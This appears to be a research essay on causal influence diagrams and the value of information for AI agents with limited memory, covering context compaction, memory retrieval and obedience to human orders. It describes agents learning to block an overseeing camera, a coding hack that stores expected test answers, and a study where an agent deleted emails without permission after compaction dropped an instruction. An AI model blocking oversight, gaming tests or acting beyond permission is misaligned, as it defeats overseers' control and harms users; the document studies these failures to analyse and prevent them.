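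The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent got 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An agent that optimised only one step ahead, with approval based on the intended behaviour, pushed in one box. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons they still performed well without blocking the camera.

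If each action takes a few later steps into account, the choice of action again depends on the rules for those steps. Farquhar and colleagues note that rewards beyond the horizon then indirectly affect the return within it, by influencing how the agent learns to act at the later steps. Their approach therefore no longer separates the decisions completely, and a test that holds later rules fixed misses this connection, which arises during training.

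Even with a horizon of one step, removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. MONA can't prevent hacks that need only one action, such as writing code that stores the expected answers to the tests. An action that sets up a later hack may also happen to earn a high reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, but they don't prove that these accidents can't happen.

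## Analysing AI agents whose memory is limited

At each step of a task, an AI agent built on a language model can act only on the text in its context window. Text that has dropped out of the window is unavailable unless something puts it back. Limited-memory diagrams suit such agents because a record of what the context contained at each step shows which information links to draw.

### From a running agent to a diagram

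*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent receives an input, reads from its memory, acts, and then updates the memory. To draw the loop, one unrolls it so that each pass has its own input, decision and memory contents. The resulting graph has no cycles, because what the agent writes at one step affects only later steps. Every item in the context at a given step has an information link to the decision at that step. If the system keeps only the last five turns, for example, older turns have no link to the decision.

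Many agents replace older text with a summary when the context window fills up, which is called *context compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps. To show this in the graph, one removes the arrows from the original text to later decisions, then adds arrows from that text to the summary and from the summary to each later decision.

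If a fixed rule, such as blanking out old tool results, produces the summary, the summary is an ordinary chance variable. If the agent writes the summary itself and training rewards it for how the task turns out, writing the summary is a decision, and the saved text plays the part of the note B. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Cursor trains its coding model this way.

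If an agent has a long-term memory store, the graph needs an extra variable for the retrieved text. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) stresses that a saved memory affects an answer only if the system retrieves it. The information link should therefore come from the retrieved text, which depends on the store and the search query.

### A three-step agent

For example, an assistant might sort a mailbox in three batches. At step 1 it receives an instruction, A, either to delete advertisements or only to list them. At each step t it sees the current batch, St, and makes a decision, Dt, about both what to do with the emails and what to write in its notes. At step 2 it also sees the notes from step 1, B1, and at step 3 it sees the notes from step 2, B2, which have replaced B1. The payoff at each step, Ut, depends on A, St and Dt.

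The six information links are A → D1, S1 → D1, S2 → D2, B1 → D2, S3 → D3 and B2 → D3. The reduction deletes none of them. The notes at step 3, for instance, are requisite because of the path

B2 ← D2 ← B1 ← D1 ← A → U3.

The diagram is also insoluble. If D3 comes last, the path Π1 → D1 ← A → U3 is active, because the agent knows B2, a descendant of D1. If D1 or D2 comes last, Π3 → D3 → U3 is active. Carey and colleagues' theorem for insoluble diagrams doesn't apply to the notes either, because they fail its hidden-route condition for the same reason as in the forgetting version of the note example.

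A small model shows that all six observations can be valuable. Suppose the instruction is a fair coin flip, the notes are exact, and the only payoff is 1 if D3 matches the instruction. The agent can pass the instruction through both sets of notes and get 1. If any one of A → D1, B1 → D2 or B2 → D3 is removed, it gets 0.5 on average. For the batches, the agent can instead be rewarded for matching St at step t.

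If the instruction stays in view, the diagram gains the links A → D2 and A → D3. At step 3 the agent now knows everything that affects U3, and the diagram is soluble. The reduction first deletes B2 → D3, so D2 no longer leads to U3. It then deletes B1 → D2.

| Observation | Agent sees only the current step and its notes | Instruction stays in view |
|---|---|---|
| instruction at step 1 | can be valuable | can be valuable, but only for step 1 |
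| instruction at steps 2 and 3 | not available | can be valuable |
| notes | can be valuable | worthless in every model |
| current batch | can be valuable | can be valuable |

Suppose an agent scores 1 at each step where it follows the instruction, and each set of notes reverses the instruction with probability 0.1. With notes alone, the agent follows the instruction with probability 1 at step 1, 0.9 at step 2 and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 at step 3, for an expected total of 2.72. Keeping the instruction in view raises the total to 3, a gain of 0.28. The loss from relying on notes grows with the number of times the agent copies the instruction. Du describes the same problem in repeated summaries, where a rare but important instruction may remain after one round of compression and disappear by the third.

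The notes are worthless in the right-hand column only because they carry no other useful information. If the agent finds something in the first batch that it needs for the third, the diagram gains the arrow S1 → U3. Both sets of notes are then requisite and the diagram is insoluble, as before. Replacing the instruction with S1 in the relay model shows that the notes can be valuable.

### Learning from a human's orders

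Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their test to a problem from *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Milli and colleagues. At each step a human orders an action and a robot decides what to do. The human's way of giving orders is fixed, so the orders are chance variables. A stands for the human's preferences, which the robot can't see. B1 and B2 are the orders, D1 and D2 are the robot's actions, and U2 and U3 are the rewards that follow. The preferences affect both the orders and the rewards. The robot sees only the current order, and its action affects the reward by changing the state of the world.

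Van Merwijk and colleagues find that the reduction deletes no links and that each order is d-connected to the next reward. They conclude that an order can be valuable, which confirms Milli and colleagues' claim that the robot can learn about its reward from the human's orders.

The printed test mistakenly leaves the robot's action out of the conditioning set, which lets nearly every observation pass. When the action is included, the path B1 ← A → U2 is still active, so the order also passes the corrected test.

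The completeness theorem also requires a soluble diagram. If each state (S) depends on the previous one and the robot sees only the current order, the diagram is not soluble. Putting D2 last fails because the path Π1 → D1 → S2 → S3 → U3 is active, and the opposite ordering fails too. The theorem then doesn't apply, but an example still confirms that seeing the order can be valuable. Suppose the preference is a fair coin flip, the first order states the preference, and the only reward is U2, which is 1 if the robot's first action matches the preference and 0 otherwise. Seeing the order then raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

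*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, differs in that the human's action also changes the state directly. Van Merwijk and colleagues add arrows for this effect and get the same result. They take this to formalise the original paper's remark that the robot has an incentive to learn.

The added arrows also open another path, B1 → S2 → U2, so the human's action can now be valuable even if it reveals nothing about preferences. If a human and a robot carry a table together, the robot needs to see which way the human is moving even if it already knows where the table should go. To separate these two reasons for observing the action, one can add a link from the preferences to the robot's decision and test the action again. It still passes in the cooperative problem, but in Milli and colleagues' problem it passes only if the order also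 carries information about the state.

The same diagram shows what a robot may lose by forgetting earlier orders. If we add the link B1 → D2, the path B1 ← A → U3 is active even though the robot knows the second order. When only the first order reveals the preference, remembering it at the second decision can be worth 0.5.

### Obedience and fairness

Carey and colleagues state that if no directed path from a human overseer's corrective instruction reaches a decision through a material observation, some optimal policy ignores the instruction.

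The mailbox assistant would be in this position if its reward were the number of emails it cleared. None of the payoffs would depend on the instruction, and the reduction would delete A → D1 and then both sets of notes. Some optimal policies would still follow the instruction if doing so didn't lower the reward, but none would if it did.

In a particular model, one has to check the observations together. If the agent can still see the instruction and also has an exact copy in its notes, neither is material by itself, yet every optimal policy may depend on the instruction. The reduced diagram avoids the mistake of treating both as unnecessary, because the links it deletes have no value even when taken together.

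The same reasoning applies to a sensitive attribute such as gender, except that here we want some optimal policy to ignore the attribute. (Carey and colleagues write that counterfactual fairness requires a path through a material observation, but "fairness" should read "unfairness" for the argument to hold.) For example, a recruiting agent might read an application at step 1 and make its choice at step 3 from its notes. If gender affects neither the payoff nor anything else the agent sees, the reduction deletes the link from gender to the first decision, even though the diagram as a whole is insoluble. If gender helps predict the payoff, hiding it at step 3 isn't enough, because the notes can carry it there, as the rewritten loan applications did in the MONA experiment.

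A path that remains after the reduction is weaker evidence when the agent forgets. Suppose the recruiting agent sees the applicant's gender both when it picks an interview time and when it books a room, and the payoff depends only on whether the two bookings match. Gender is then like the irrelevant coin that the agent saw at two decisions. The reduction keeps both links, but Lee and Bareinboim's criterion shows that the agent needs neither, so an auditor who stopped after the reduction would raise a false alarm.

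It is still open whether that criterion catches every such case, so "not ruled out" does not mean "possible" for a forgetful agent. Once a sound test has deleted the links, we can safely say that some optimal policy ignores gender. Showing that the diagram could lead an agent to use gender requires either a theorem that covers the diagram or a model in which this happens. Similarly, a designer who wants an instruction to matter can't assume it will just because no test has ruled it out.

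### Measuring the effect of a memory

Researchers have recently begun to measure how single memories affect language-model agents by adding or removing them. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13. This last comparison best isolates the instruction's effect, because both groups of sessions used the same summaries and mailboxes.

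The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). In a larger set of tests, the compaction methods kept 17% of such instructions on average. Wang and colleagues then had a small model copy the user's instructions into a separate list, which the agent still saw after compaction. The list kept over 90% of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% on questions with two possible answers.

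*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) scores each memory separately. GPT-4.1 answers a question without any memory, with one memory, and with an altered version of that memory. The memory's utility is the score with it minus the score without any. The method keeps a memory if its utility is positive and the altered version does no better. On 87 questions about long conversations, the average utility was +0.307 for useful memories, −0.009 for irrelevant ones and −0.033 for deliberately misleading ones.

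Answers based on the memories selected by the new method scored 0.846 on average, compared with 0.839 for ordinary similarity search, 0.515 for the full conversation history and 0.429 for no memory. Despite its similar score, similarity search retrieved nearly all of the misleading memories, while the new method retrieved none. However, the new method used the correct answers to score memories and labels that marked the harmful ones, and an agent would normally have neither.

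If an agent would never have retrieved a memory, removing it from storage shows no effect, however useful the memory would have been. Behnam and Wang found that agents would never have retrieved 54% of the memories needed to answer questions on one benchmark, LongMemEval, and 67% on another, LoCoMo. They therefore reserve some places in the context for memories chosen at random with known probabilities, and compare average scores with and without each memory.

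On LongMemEval, this raised the chance of ranking a needed memory above an unneeded one from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.66. The memories to test already included the relevant ones, but practical ways of choosing which memories to test found almost none of them. The value of a memory also varied greatly between questions, so an average over past questions didn't show which memories to keep.

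In the same experiments, the proportion of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until the agent had retrieved every memory it needed, then rose to 0.73. Each of these memories could appear useless if measured alone, like a single bit in the exclusive-or examples.

Other differences between the two conditions can also look like an effect of memory. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports an apparent gain of 37 percentage points that shrank to 1 point once both conditions used the same program to read the answers. *ConMem* (2026) compares pairs of answers produced under conditions that differ only in access to one memory. Because a model's answers can vary even when that access stays the same, a separate check tests whether the answer used the memory.

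Even a well-controlled experiment of this kind doesn't measure the value of information. It keeps the agent's policy π fixed and estimates

E[U | π, memory shown] − E[U | π, memory withheld],

whereas the value of information compares the best policy with the memory to the best policy without it. The measured effect can be negative, as it was for the misleading memories, while the value of information never is.

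The measured effect of erasing a memory can also be larger or smaller than the memory's value. Suppose the agent in the note example remembers the coin and has an exact note, but never reads the note. If someone erases the memory, the agent guesses heads, so the measured effect is 0.5. But the memory's value is 0, because an agent that planned for the loss would read the note. If instead the note is pure noise and the agent always guesses heads despite remembering the coin, the measured effect is 0 and the value is 0.5.

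In general, if the fixed policy is optimal with the memory, the measured effect is at least as large as the value of information, because the policy may perform poorly without the memory. If the policy is optimal without the memory, the measured effect is no larger than the value of information. Training a separate agent for each condition would come closer to the right comparison, but only if both agents ended up close to optimal.

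### How an analysis goes wrong

A diagram can leave out a memory channel. Salle and colleagues found that coding agents recover their goal and progress after compaction by rereading their own files, so a diagram that included only the summary would understate what the agents remember. An agent's later messages can also be a memory channel, because the agent may repeat an instruction in them, as Wang and colleagues observed in some sessions.

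Software that draws diagrams automatically won't necessarily catch such omissions. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model builds a diagram of its task with the pycid library, and a program checks the diagram for errors such as cycles or disconnected parts. A graph with a missing memory link can pass these checks. A better check is to repeat the run with a different original instruction while holding fixed everything that, according to the diagram, the agent observes at a later step. If the agent's choices at that step change by more than chance would explain, the diagram is missing a channel.

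The opposite mistake is to draw a memory that no agent reads. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, the system saved records that never reached the models, so earlier experiments had compared two conditions that both lacked memory.

A trained agent may also be far from optimal. Wang and colleagues' agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when it had just seen the instruction again. When Salle and colleagues tested agents on reproducing research papers, giving GPT-5.3-Codex access to a saved copy of its full history lowered its average score from 0.38 to about 0.24. The test covered only three papers, with two runs each, but an optimal agent would not do worse with an extra file it could ignore. So if removing an observation that the graph marks as worthless changes an agent's behaviour or score, this doesn't refute the graphical test, because the agent may be using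 the observation unnecessarily.

Finally, the agent's goal may differ from the utility in the diagram. In another of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, basing their code on it or using the internet. The first summary left out about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth about two. The main score was the proportion of software tests passed, which doesn't depend on whether the agent obeyed the rules. If that score is the utility, remembering the rules has no value, and an agent that forgets them may even score higher. If the utility includes a penalty for breaking the rules, remembering them can be valuable. The training reward may suggest which utility to draw, but training doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it.
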